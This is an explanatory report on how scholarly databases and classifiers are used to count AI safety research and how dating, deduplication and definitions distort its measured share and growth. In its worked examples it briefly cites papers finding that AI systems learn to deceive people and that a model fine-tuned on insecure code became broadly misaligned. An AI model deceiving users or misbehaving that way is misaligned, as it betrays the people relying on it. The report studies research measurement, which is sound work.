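# How reliable scholarly databases are for measuring the growth of AI safety research

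## How a count of AI safety papers is made

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how to prevent it. It covers problems such as models that fail on unfamiliar inputs and models that pursue goals their designers never intended. The field has no register, so funders, journalists and campaigners usually rely on bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, to estimate its size and growth. An analyst takes a large database of paper records, runs a program that picks out the ones about safety, and counts them by year. The often-repeated figure that safety makes up 2% of AI research comes from a count of this kind.

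A bibliographic database is a collection of records of scholarly works, linked to their authors, institutions, venues, funders and citations. Each record should represent one work. A count uses these records rather than the papers themselves, so errors such as a wrong year, a missing abstract or a duplicate under another title affect the total.

### Where the records come from

The oldest of these databases served librarians and, later, research managers. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, trace them back to Eugene Garfield's Science Citation Index of 1963, which covered 613 journals and grew into the commercial Web of Science. Elsevier launched its rival, Scopus, in 2004. Both are selective, whereas OpenAlex, a free database, includes nearly anything that looks scholarly. Alperin, Portenoy and colleagues (2024), working with OpenAlex staff, found in *An analysis of the suitability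 of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* that OpenAlex had 74.3 million articles for 2013–2022, against 30.4 million in Scopus. The two databases still rank countries by output almost identically, so the choice of database can more than double a total while barely changing a comparison.

Most records begin at a registration agency, where whoever registers a DOI (a permanent identifier for a work) also deposits some descriptive data. Journal publishers and most preprint servers (sites where researchers post papers before or without peer review) register with Crossref. arXiv, the largest preprint server and the main one for AI, registers with DataCite instead. Van Eck and Waltman analysed 763,951 Crossref preprint records from 2023 and 2024 in *Crossref as a source of open bibliographic metadata for preprints*, and for this reason none came from arXiv. An analyst who counted AI preprints in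 Crossref alone would miss most of them.

Crossref requires only a title and a publication date for a preprint; the abstract, authors, affiliations and reference list are optional. Crossref also does not clean the metadata publishers send, as Borrego and Urbano point out.

Larger databases then collect and merge these deposits. Three matter most for AI safety counts.

- **OpenAlex** is the successor to Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft decided in 2021 to discontinue. Priem, Piwowar and Orr (2022), in *OpenAlex*, describe a launch timed for the day the old service closed, 1 January 2022, with about 209 million works. OpenAlex's *How it's built* lists its inputs today: Crossref, DataCite, PubMed, arXiv, thousands of university repositories, and text from more than 50 million open PDFs and web pages.
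- **Semantic Scholar**, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, draws on more than 50 sources, including Crossref, arXiv and its own web crawler. It held about 205 million papers in January 2023, according to Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues (2023), in *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*.
- **The Merged Academic Corpus** belongs to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and its data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). It holds over 280 million articles. ETO's *Documentation* names five sources: arXiv, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, the commercial database The Lens, and Papers with Code, a platform for machine learning papers. Licences prevent ETO from publishing the corpus itself, but its public dashboard, the Research Almanac, shows counts from it.

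The databases take records from one another. A single arXiv preprint can reach the Merged Academic Corpus directly, through Semantic Scholar, and through OpenAlex, and a mistake made early in the chain is copied into the later databases. Five sources that agree may therefore all have taken their record from the same deposit.

### One paper, five steps

*AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) argues that current AI systems have learned to deceive people, and proposes legal and technical remedies. Few readers would dispute that it is a safety paper. It goes through five steps before it is counted in a trend line.

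**It gets a record.** In fact it gets at least three.

| Copy | Identifier | Date on the record |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv preprint | DOI from DataCite | August 2023 |
| Article in the journal *Patterns* | DOI from Crossref | 10 May 2024 |
| University of Hong Kong repository entry, created October 2024 | The repository's own permanent link, plus the journal's DOI | 10 May 2024 |

The journal's Crossref record probably has a title but no abstract, because *Patterns* is a Cell Press journal and Cell Press's owner, Elsevier, deposited no abstracts with Crossref in 2023 or 2024. The arXiv record has both.

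**Each database assigns the paper a year.** The Merged Academic Corpus takes the earliest year that any of its sources gives, which here is 2023. OpenAlex also favors early dates, but only among those of the "primary" copy, which for a journal article is the publisher's version. OpenAlex's *Attributes* notes that other copies may be earlier. This rule puts the paper in 2024. Neither rule is wrong, since the first dates when the work became public and the second when it reached its final form. But an analyst who switches from one database to the other moves papers between years without changing any records.

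OpenAlex merges the versions of a paper into one record, called a work. It calls each copy a location, and OpenAlex's *Locations* puts the number of copies at about 650 million. According to its *Works Overview*, OpenAlex treats copies that share an identifier as the same work and matches the others approximately, by title and author names. The Hong Kong entry names the journal article's DOI, so it is certain to merge with that article.

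ETO's rule is more explicit. It first strips punctuation, accents, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts. It then treats two records as duplicates if they share two of four fields (title, abstract, reference list and DOI), or one of the four plus either the year or the authors' last names. It can also match records with nearly identical text, but only within the same year. The preprint and the journal article on AI deception have different DOIs, and their abstracts differ by a few words, but ETO merges them because their titles and authors match. However, ETO has no author data for 21% of its articles. If either of these records had lacked its author list, the paper would have counted twice unless the reference lists matched, because the years, 2023 and 2024, also differ.

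Some pairs are hard to match under any such rule. In February 2025 a team posted a preprint showing that a language model trained to write insecure code also began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Willison (2025) reproduced its abstract on a programming blog, with the title *Emergent Misalignment* and eight authors. The *Nature* article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), has a new title, a new abstract, a ninth author and a publication date of 14 January 2026. ETO's rule would almost certainly count these as two articles from different years. Semantic Scholar's method would probably miss the match too, because it compares only papers with similar titles, and Kinney and colleagues acknowledge that authors sometimes change a title almost completely. Two may still be the right count, since the *Nature*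 article refers to the preprint as previous work and adds new experiments on how the effect develops during training.

Programs called classifiers label the papers, since nobody can read 280 million of them. ETO uses two in sequence. The first identifies papers about AI, and ETO trained it on arXiv papers, whose authors choose subject tags when they submit. The second identifies papers about safety, under a definition that covers robustness, misspecified goals, unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment. A paper enters the safety count only if it passes both. Only papers from 2010 onwards with an English title or abstract are eligible.

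Both classifiers work from very little text. For the 51% of articles in the corpus that have no abstract in any language, they have only the title. The title "AI deception" makes its subject clear, but many safety papers have titles that don't. Merging records also helps here, because it can add the arXiv abstract to a journal record that lacks one.

OpenAlex's classifier uses a work's title, abstract and journal or repository name to assign up to three topics from a fixed list of 4,516, and marks one as the main topic. About 10% of works get no topic, according to OpenAlex's *Topics*. A count by main topic leaves out a safety paper whose strongest match is, say, computer vision, whereas ETO's labels can overlap freely.

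In the Merged Academic Corpus, the paper adds one to the total for 2023. That total is never final, because ETO adds new data every week, including for past years. ETO warns that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete. The delay between a paper's appearance and its complete record is called the indexing lag. OpenAlex changes daily, and its staff rebuilt the whole system in 2025. A count from either database needs the date it was made and, ideally, a snapshot, which is a frozen copy of the data that lets others repeat the count.

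### Level, growth and share

People can calculate three different numbers from the yearly totals, and they often switch between them when making claims about AI safety research. Here, *S* is the number of safety papers in a year, and *A* is the number of all AI papers that year, including safety papers.

- Level = *S*
- Growth factor = *S* in the later year ÷ *S* in the earlier year
- Share = *S* ÷ *A*

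In an invented example, researchers publish 500 safety papers among 25,000 AI papers in year 0, and 1,500 among 50,000 in year 5. The level in year 5 is 1,500 papers. The growth factor is 3, or growth of 200%, since percentage growth is the factor minus one. Growth of 312% therefore means a factor of 4.12. The share rises by only half, from 2% to 3%, because the total number of AI papers doubled.

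Now let a database miss some of the papers.

| What the database holds | Safety papers, year 0 | Safety papers, year 5 | Growth factor | AI papers, year 5 | Share, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 500 | 1,500 | 3 | 50,000 | 3% |
| 80% of all papers in both years | 400 | 1,200 | 3 | 40,000 | 3% |
| 80% of all papers in year 0, 60% in year 5 | 400 | 900 | 2.25 | 30,000 | 3% |
| 60% of safety papers and 80% of all AI papers, in both years | 300 | 900 | 3 | 40,000 | 2.25% |

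An error that changes every year's count by the same proportion leaves the growth factor unchanged. If the database holds the same fraction of safety papers each year, that fraction cancels when one year's count is divided by another's. If the fraction moves from *c*₀ to *c*₁, the measured growth is the true growth times *c*₁/*c*₀, which in the third row is 3 × 0.6/0.8 = 2.25. Similarly, an error that changes the counts of safety papers and all AI papers by the same proportion leaves the share unchanged. If the database holds different fractions of the two, the measured share is the true share times the fraction for safety papers divided by the fraction for all AI papers.

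A badly incomplete database can still give a sound trend, and a nearly complete one can give a false trend, because the errors that distort trends are those that change over time, such as indexing lag, and those that affect safety papers more than the rest of AI.

### How often the label is right

Missing papers only ever lower a count. Classifiers make mistakes in both directions, and it takes three measures to describe them.

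Suppose a classifier sorts ten AI papers, four of which are about safety. It labels five papers "safety", three that are about safety and two that are not. Its precision is the fraction of labelled papers that are about safety, 3 out of 5, or 60%. Its recall is the fraction of safety papers that it labels, 3 out of 4, or 75%. Its false-positive rate is the fraction of non-safety papers that it labels, 2 out of 6, or 33%. An analyst who counts the labelled papers would report five safety papers when there are only four. In general, the reported count equals the true count times recall divided by precision, here 4 × 0.75/0.6 = 5.

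ETO measured a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% for its safety classifier on papers that its staff had labelled by hand. At face value, these figures mean the count is about 9% too high, because the classifier wrongly includes slightly more papers than it misses. This error is small, and if the percentage stayed constant over time, it would not affect the growth factor.

It may not be so small across the whole AI literature, because precision depends on how common safety papers are among the papers being classified. If the ten-paper classifier were given 100 papers, still with four about safety, and kept the same recall and false-positive rate, it would find three of the four and wrongly label 32 of the other 96 as safety papers. Its precision would fall from 60% to about 9%. ETO drew its hand-labelled papers partly from safety-related conferences and workshops, so safety papers are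 probably more common among them than in AI research at large.

A classifier with constant error rates can still misstate growth. In the earlier invented example, the field grows from 500 safety papers in year 0 to 1,500 in year 5. A classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate in both years finds 400 of the safety papers in year 0 and wrongly includes 245 of the 24,500 other papers, for a total of 645. In year 5 it finds 1,200 and wrongly includes 485, for a total of 1,685. The measured growth factor is 2.6 instead of 3 because the false positives grew with the rest of AI research, which grew more slowly than safety research.

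## Published estimates of safety's share of AI research

The 2% figure comes from ETO, which has counted safety papers three times for its Research Almanac, each time over a six-year window that starts one year later than the previous one. *The state of global AI safety research* gives about 30,000 articles for 2017–2022, with growth of 315% and a 2% share of AI research. *Still a drop in the bucket* gives about 45,000 articles for 2018–2023, with growth of 312% and a share of about 2%. ETO measures growth from the first year of a window to the last, so the yearly count slightly more than quadrupled in both windows.

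The news site Semafor got the first count before its release. *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* took the 2% as a sign that people were talking about safety more than they were studying it, though it granted that 30,000 papers sounds like a lot for such a young technology. Semafor also reported that safety made up 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, but only 1% of the papers by Chinese authors. Because the world share is an average of national shares, weighted by how much each country publishes, it can fall when countries with low safety shares publish more, even if no country's own share changes.

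ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the window to 2019–2024. ETO's country tables for those years list 11,829 safety articles with an author at an American organization, 21% of the world total, and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one, 12%. Both figures imply a world total of about 56,000, though it could be anywhere from 55,000 to 57,500 because the percentages in the table are rounded. For AI research as a whole, ETO lists 459,932 articles with an author at a Chinese organization, 25% of the total, and the full table is consistent with a total of 1.8 to 1.9 million. Safety's share for 2019–2024 is therefore about 3%.

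Growth in this window ranges from 66% in the United States to 365% in China and 1,481% in India. If each of the ten countries in the safety table grew at a steady rate, together they published roughly 2.6 times as many safety articles in 2024 as in 2019, well below the factor of about 4.1 for the world in the earlier windows. The world factor for this window could be higher, because these ten countries account for at most 57% of the articles. The rest have authors elsewhere or no recorded country. Indexing lag probably also lowers the 2024 count.

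### Why the share stayed at 2%

ETO attributes the flat share to the growth of AI research as a whole. ETO's *The state of global AI research* puts the whole field at about 1.2 million articles for 2017–2022, with growth of 121%. That growth is too small to have kept the share flat. Safety research grew by a factor of 4.15 and AI research by a factor of 2.21, so safety's share of a single year's papers must have nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022 (4.15/2.21 = 1.88).

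ETO's 2% is safety's share over all six years combined, so it doesn't show how the share rose. The yearly shares can be estimated by assuming that the safety and AI counts each grew at a constant rate. If a count multiplies by *r* each year, its six-year total is the first year's count times (*r*⁶ − 1)/(*r* − 1). For safety, *r* is the fifth root of 4.15, or 1.33. For AI, it is the fifth root of 2.21, or 1.17. Working backwards from the totals gives these estimates.

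| | 2017 | 2022 | Growth factor | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | 2,200 | 9,100 | 4.15 | 30,000 |
| AI articles | 130,000 | 287,000 | 2.21 | 1,200,000 |
| Share | 1.7% | 3.2% | 1.88 | 2.5% |

Real growth was surely less smooth, but any path that fits ETO's figures must have the same 1.88-fold rise in the share. Quoting the 2% figure for 2022 understates that year's share by more than a third.

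Rounding also hides some of the rise. ETO reported a share of 2% for the earlier window, but 30,000 safety articles out of 1.2 million AI articles is 2.5%. In the next window, 2018–2023, the share for 45,000 safety articles would round to 2% only if there were more than 1.8 million AI articles. ETO's tables for 2019–2024, a year later, imply only slightly more than 1.8 million, so unless its database shrank between the two releases, the share for 2018–2023 was already closer to 3%.

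The similar shares in the two announcements are also not independent confirmation, because their six-year windows overlap by five years. The two figures would likely be similar even if safety's share of AI research were changing quickly.

### What ETO counts as safety

ETO wrote its own definition because the field has no standard one. It covers research focused on making sure AI systems "perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. "Focused on" means that safety must be the paper's main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of a paper on something else isn't enough. Where a system's makers do not say what they intend, ETO assumes they do not want outcomes a reasonable person would condemn, such as illegal discrimination by a credit-scoring program. Side effects must follow directly from what a deployed system does, so a paper on how widespread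 AI might eventually destabilize certain governments would not count.

ETO adds lists of topics that normally count and topics that normally do not. The table applies these rules to some hard cases.

| Paper | Safety? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples: inputs altered to make a model fail | Yes | Robustness to malicious inputs is on ETO's list |
| A method for explaining a model's decisions | Yes | Explainability is on the list |
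| Measuring or reducing unwanted bias in a model | Yes | Undesired bias is on the list |
| An argument for one theory of fairness over another | No | ETO leaves out debate about what fairness is, but includes methods that put a given definition into practice |
| Testing a driverless car's vision in fog | Yes | It concerns robustness and testing in real conditions |
| A more accurate lane detector for driverless cars | Probably not | Better accuracy in general has only indirect relevance |
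| An AI camera that warns drowsy human drivers | No | The danger exists without AI, and AI is the remedy |
| Training a model without exposing personal records | Usually not | ETO leaves out most privacy-preserving machine learning |
| A research agenda for AI alignment | No | ETO leaves out research agendas |
| A proposal to license AI developers | Usually not | Policy research mostly shapes incentives, not systems |

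Some of these results would surprise people who work on AI safety, since ETO excludes a research agenda for keeping advanced AI under human control but includes a method for explaining a loan decision. Papers that mainly reframe a problem, as much early theoretical work on alignment does, are also less likely to count. ETO excludes studies of AI safety research too, so the Almanac's total would not include any of the studies behind the counts in this section.

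Policy papers are the hardest to classify. ETO's list of included topics contains "interventions related to AI governance", but another rule makes public policy research less likely to qualify even if it discusses safety. Two careful readers could therefore classify the same paper on auditing requirements differently. In unclear cases, ETO tells its readers to assume a paper is not about safety, which lowers the count.

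The safety total depends partly on whether work on driverless cars counts as safety research. ETO counts about 23,000 articles on autonomy for 2019–2024, a topic that includes self-driving technology and systems of several cooperating machines. For every tenth of these articles reclassified as safety or non-safety, the safety total of about 56,000 would change by about 4%. That change is modest, but bias, explainability and robustness are also large topics, and excluding all of them would give a very different total.

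ETO made the definition broad on purpose and warns that readers with longer-term concerns may have a different body of research in mind. The research clusters it highlighted with its first count show this breadth, covering data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection, which means recognizing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. The share of AI research that aims to prevent catastrophes must therefore be smaller than the Almanac's 2%, unless ETO's classifier misses a great many such papers.

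### What ETO counts as AI

ETO's denominator is all English-language AI articles. ETO leaves out Chinese-language publications because, it says, Chinese policies have made them hard to obtain. Including work published only in Chinese would lower the world share if that work has as low a safety share as the English-language work of Chinese organizations, which is 1.5% in the newest tables.

ETO's AI label is broad. ETO runs separate models for AI, computer vision, natural language processing (work on text and speech) and robotics, and labels a paper as AI if any of them picks it out. The labeled papers include many that apply AI to other fields. In its announcement of the 2019–2024 data, ETO counted nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of all AI research. Among companies, the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity utility, published more AI articles in those years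 than Baidu, Meta or Nvidia.

Whether a tumor-detection paper belongs in the denominator depends on the question. A funder asking how much of the effort to build more capable AI goes into safety would exclude it, while someone asking how much AI research of any kind considers safety would include it. Removing all medical articles would raise the 2019–2024 share from about 3.0% to 3.4%, assuming none of them is about safety.

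*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) compared the model that finds AI papers with its predecessor at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The 2019 version had a precision of 83% and a recall of 85% on arXiv papers held back from training, and its successor reached 89% and 87%. The model was trained on arXiv papers, and AI papers are probably rarer in the world's literature than on arXiv, so its precision is probably lower across that literature. Unrelated papers that it counts as AI would make safety's share look smaller than it is.

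Schoeberl and colleagues also tried three other ways of finding AI papers among 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards. One was a keyword search, and another used the fields of study that a program assigned to each paper. The third grouped papers into clusters by their citations and kept every paper in any cluster where most papers were about AI.

| Method | AI publications found | Share of papers from top AI conferences found |
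|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.5 million | 50% |
| Fields of study | 2.7 million | 44% |
| Model trained on arXiv tags | 2.7 million | 81% |
| Citation clusters | 1.7 million | 76% |

The arXiv-trained model did best, a little ahead of the citation clusters and far ahead of the other two methods, which supports ETO's choice. But all four methods agreed on only about 595,000 of the 5 million publications that at least one of them labelled as AI. The totals from keyword search and the arXiv model differ by less than a tenth, yet only about half of the papers each one found were also found by the other.

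ETO labels a paper as safety only if it already has the AI label, so its safety count also leaves out any safety papers among the conference papers that the arXiv-trained model missed. Schoeberl and colleagues' examples of missed papers include one on releasing data without exposing individuals and one on correcting for selection bias. If the model is more likely to miss work at the edges of AI, and safety research has a larger proportion of its papers there than other AI research does, the measured share will be too low. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect.

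Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) uses a narrower denominator in its yearly survey of the field. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts AI publications within computer science only. It takes them from OpenAlex and labels them with a program that matches titles and abstracts to a list of 15,000 topics. It finds about 258,000 for 2024, up 6.3% from 2023. ETO's Almanac totals for 2019–2024 average more than 300,000 a year, which is more than Stanford HAI counts in any single year.

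### Counts of conference papers

AI researchers publish much of their most influential work at annual conferences, where reviewers accept about a quarter of the papers submitted. Two studies from 2026 measured safety's share of the accepted papers. They cover far fewer papers than ETO does, but they include every paper the conferences accepted, with almost no missing titles or abstracts.

One study used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 onwards. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety (the safety of frontier AI and the problem of misaligned goals), reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general work on capabilities. It placed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

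The other study, Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026), tested whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that none of the safety papers in its set named Black communities. It covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: the same three, the general AI conference AAAI, three on natural language processing, and three on ethics and society. Newer DeepSeek models identified the safety papers in two stages. The first stage kept any paper that might be about safety, 3,172 in all. The second reread these with longer instructions and dropped those where safety was only a side note, which left 2,182.

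| Year | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Silva and Oduro's ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) | not covered |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 (0.7%) | 34 of 6,946 (0.5%) |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 79 of 9,672 (0.8%) | 126 of 16,935 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) | 160 of 10,736 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) | 580 of 14,513 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.4%) |
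| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) | not covered |

The shares never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points, and both series show the same jump between 2023 and 2024. This agreement is limited confirmation because the two studies are far from independent. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 59% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's set, and the two studies have exactly the same number of papers from those conferences for 2020, 2022 and 2023. Both studies also classify papers with DeepSeek models, using four classes with almost the same names and definitions. If those models tend to misread a certain kind of abstract, both studies probably contain the same mistake.

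The rise in safety's share isn't limited to three conferences, since the share barely changes when AAAI, the language conferences and the ethics conferences are added. The trend also holds under a second, stricter reading of the papers.

Silva and Oduro's own checks give better evidence about the labels. They reran samples of the papers through Gemma 4, a model from a different developer, and it agreed with DeepSeek on whether to keep or drop a paper 98% of the time. One of the researchers then read the papers on which the models disagreed. In 18 of 30 disagreements, DeepSeek had kept a paper the reader would have dropped, and it never dropped one the reader would have kept. These errors inflate the first-stage count, but the second stage is meant to remove such papers. The second stage tests whether safety is central to a paper, and this was the least stable label. The models agreed on it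 85% of the time, but most papers pass the test, so the models would often agree by chance. A statistic that corrects for this, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.46. Another, less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.79. The human reader judged 34 disagreements on this test and found DeepSeek's label right in 29.

The two studies' totals are similar, but their counts for individual topics differ. The three-conference study put 298 papers under adversarial robustness. Silva and Oduro put only 127 there, despite covering more conferences, but they found more papers on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 761 against 657, and on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), 422 against 286.

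The growth in safety's share is much less certain than its level. From 2020 to 2025, the share rose 8.6-fold in the three-conference study and 13-fold in Silva and Oduro's. Almost all of this difference comes from 2020, when one study found 26 safety papers and the other 34, so a small number of borderline labels can change the growth estimate substantially. If Silva and Oduro's models had labelled 15 more papers as safety that year, the share would have been 0.7% and the rise ninefold.

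### How the definition changes the trend

Silva and Oduro deliberately chose a narrow definition, following the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies. It covers research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable AI systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. It excludes several topics that ETO includes. Papers on social bias in language models normally go in the ethics class, and papers on explaining the decisions of ordinary models or attacking image classifiers go in the reliability class. Papers on attacking language models count as safety.

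That last rule affects the trend. A team that studied how to fool image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2024 would move from the reliability class to the safety class, even though the kind of work it does had barely changed. Many researchers did turn to language models in these years, so part of the rise in Silva and Oduro's series reflects a change in which systems people study. Their data cannot show how large this part is, but they do show that interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while attacks, defenses, evaluations and methods for constraining models rose from 18% to 60%.

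Including ethics papers raises safety's share of AI research and flattens its trend. Silva and Oduro counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025. Adding them to the safety papers gives the following.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth factor of the count | Growth factor of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 | 13 |
| Safety and ethics | 352 (5.1%) | 2,495 (12.4%) | 7 | 2.4 |

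The combined class differs from ETO's definition because it includes privacy, which ETO mostly leaves out, and lacks the explainability and robustness work that Silva and Oduro put under reliability. Even so, it shows how a broader definition can lower measured growth. Ethics research was already established in 2020, and adding a large, slowly growing body of work to a small, quickly growing one produces a total that grows slowly. With the same papers, conferences and labels, changing the definition reduces the share's growth factor from 13 to 2.4.

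Stanford HAI uses keywords to count conference papers on what it calls responsible AI, which covers four subjects: security and safety, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and privacy and data governance. Across six conferences, the number of these papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. Security and safety was the largest subject in 2025, with 641 papers, followed by fairness with 462, transparency with 405 and privacy with 248. Some papers belong to more than one subject.

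At the four general conferences in the set (AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), responsible AI made up about 8% of accepted papers in 2025, and Stanford HAI describes this share as flat since 2019. In the language-model count, safety rose from 0.3% to 6.1% at three of these conferences over the same years. Both results can be true because fairness, privacy and explainability already had an established literature in 2019, while research on the safety of frontier models barely existed. Someone could therefore cite a 2026 count of much the same conferences to argue either that safety has stood still or that it has grown rapidly.

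Studies that use the word "safety" can define it very differently. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) include robustness, uncertainty and verification in safety. They studied collaboration between safety and ethics researchers, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one community. To select the papers, they searched titles and abstracts for keywords, then asked a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each paper's main contribution was to ethics or safety.

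Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers to the newer set. The two studies mostly agree on ethics but not on safety. Silva and Oduro's first stage put 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers in the ethics class. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, it put only 27% under safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. Silva and Oduro attribute the general machine learning group to safety words that have another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, a method for training a system on recorded data. For this group, the disagreement may reflect an error in the keyword search as much as a difference in definition.

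### The estimates side by side

The conference studies report a safety share of 6% for 2025, which isn't directly comparable with ETO's figure of about 3% because ETO pools six years. Over 2019–2024, the same window as ETO's newest tables, the three-conference study finds 585 safety papers among 31,566, or 1.9%. The share at these selective conferences is lower than ETO's share for the literature as a whole because the study counts a narrower set of topics. Its share for 2024 alone was 4.2%, more than twice the pooled figure, because the safety papers were concentrated in the last years of the window.

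The conference studies also leave out workshop papers, preprints that never reached a conference, and company reports, where a good deal of safety research appears. Because these studies count only accepted papers, the shares they report depend partly on how favorably reviewers view safety research.

| Estimate | What counts as safety | Denominator | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first count | Broad, including robustness, explainability, bias and alignment | About 1.2 million English-language AI articles | 2017–2022 | About 30,000 articles, growth of 315%, share of 2% (2.5% from the totals) |
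| ETO, second count | Same | All English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 articles, growth of 312%, share of about 2% |
| ETO, third count | Same | 1.8 to 1.9 million English-language AI articles, calculated from country tables | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 articles and a share of about 3%, calculated from country tables |
| Semafor, from ETO's data | Same | AI articles by authors in one country | 2017–2021 | 5% for American authors, 1% for Chinese authors |
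| Three-conference study | Narrow: safety of frontier AI and misaligned goals | 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | 0.3% in 2019, 6.1% in 2025, 8.3% in 2026 without NeurIPS |
| Silva and Oduro, safety only | Narrow: highly capable systems, misuse, loss of control, catastrophic risk | 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| Silva and Oduro, safety and ethics added together | The same, plus fairness, privacy, accountability and other harms to people | Same | 2020–2025 | 5.1% in 2020, 12.4% in 2025 |
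| Stanford HAI | Responsible AI: security and safety, fairness, transparency, privacy | Papers accepted at AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2025 | About 8%, flat since 2019 |

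## Records with the wrong publication year

Growth figures for safety research divide one year's count by another's, so they depend on the publication year in each record. A wrong year moves a paper from one year's count to another's without changing the total. Whether this distorts a trend depends on which years lose papers and which gain them. It is also hard to decide what counts as a wrong year, because one paper can have half a dozen dates, and more than one of them could reasonably count as the publication date.

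### The dates of one paper

| Date | What happened | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Submission or acceptance | A journal received the paper, or its editors agreed to publish it | The journal, on the article's web page |
| Posting | Someone put a preprint online | Whoever registers the preprint |
| Online publication | The publisher put the article on its website | The publisher |
| Issue | The journal issue or proceedings volume came out | The publisher |
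| DOI registration | The registration agency received its first record of the paper | The agency's own system |
| Update | The publisher sent a corrected or fuller record | The agency's own system |

A request for "articles from March 2023" can return different sets of papers, depending on which type of date it uses. Crossref's *Date types in the REST API* recommends the publication or posting date for studies of past output, because it shows when a work became public. For people watching for new papers, it recommends the registration date, which is always in the past, whereas publication dates are sometimes in the future.

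Crossref checks only that the dates publishers submit are real calendar dates, according to a staff member in the Crossref forum thread *Date fields in CrossRef*, so it rejects 30 February but accepts a date in the wrong decade. Crossref also encourages publishers to register old works, so a paper from the 1980s may have a registration date in the 2020s.

Some publishers supply only a year, and Crossref then fills in 1 January. Wong (2025), in *Publications on Jan 1*, counted about 1.6 million OpenAlex works dated 1 January 2024 and about 22,000 dated 2 January. A Crossref manager replied that the probable causes were this default and publishers registering papers in bulk at the start of the year. The default doesn't affect yearly counts, but a monthly chart of safety papers would show a jump every January, and a comparison of papers before and after a June event would place all of that year's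 year-only records before it.

### The earliest-date rule

When a work has several dates, databases use different rules to choose its publication year. Dimensions, a commercial database, uses the earlier of the print and online dates. Scopus uses the year of the journal issue, according to *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026). OpenAlex's stated policy, in *Fixing data errors*, is to use the earliest date on the record. An older OpenAlex help page gives two examples. One work came out in 2003, but its record also had a publication date of 2017 and an indexing date of 2025, so OpenAlex chose 2003. Another appeared in 2016 in a volume that came out in 2017, so OpenAlex chose 2016.

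ETO also uses the earliest year in its Merged Academic Corpus, but it chooses from the years given by all the corpus's sources rather than the dates of one copy. This corrects years that are too late if at least one source has the right year, but a single year that is too early makes the result wrong. If four sources correctly give 2021 and a fifth gives 2012 by mistake, the corpus dates the paper to 2012.

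The protection also works only for records that ETO has already merged, and ETO's matching rules depend partly on the year. A wrong year can therefore prevent a merge and leave the paper in the corpus twice, once under each year.

ETO dates a paper by its earliest version, but where versions have different titles or abstracts in the same language, it keeps those of the most recently published version, which may have come out years later. The effect is negligible for *AI deception*, because its 2023 and 2024 abstracts differ by a few words. It could be larger if, for example, a 2018 preprint on fooling text classifiers had its abstract rewritten in 2023 to mention the safety of language models. ETO's safety classifier would use the 2023 abstract, and the paper would be counted as safety research from 2018. Errors of this kind add papers to the early years, which lowers measured growth. ETO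 does not report how many abstracts change this much between versions.

### How often two databases disagree about the year

Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, matched Web of Science records from 2021 to 2023 by DOI to a February 2024 snapshot of OpenAlex. They excluded records whose document type differed between the databases, then compared publication years for the remaining 5,936,235 articles and reviews. The year differed for 480,884 of these, or 8.1%.

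| OpenAlex's year compared with Web of Science's | Records | Share of disagreements | Checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more years earlier | 1,893 | 0.4% | 20 |
| Two or three years earlier | 23,166 | 4.8% | 20 |
| One year earlier | 392,681 | 81.7% | 276 |
| One year later | 58,526 | 12.2% | 38 |
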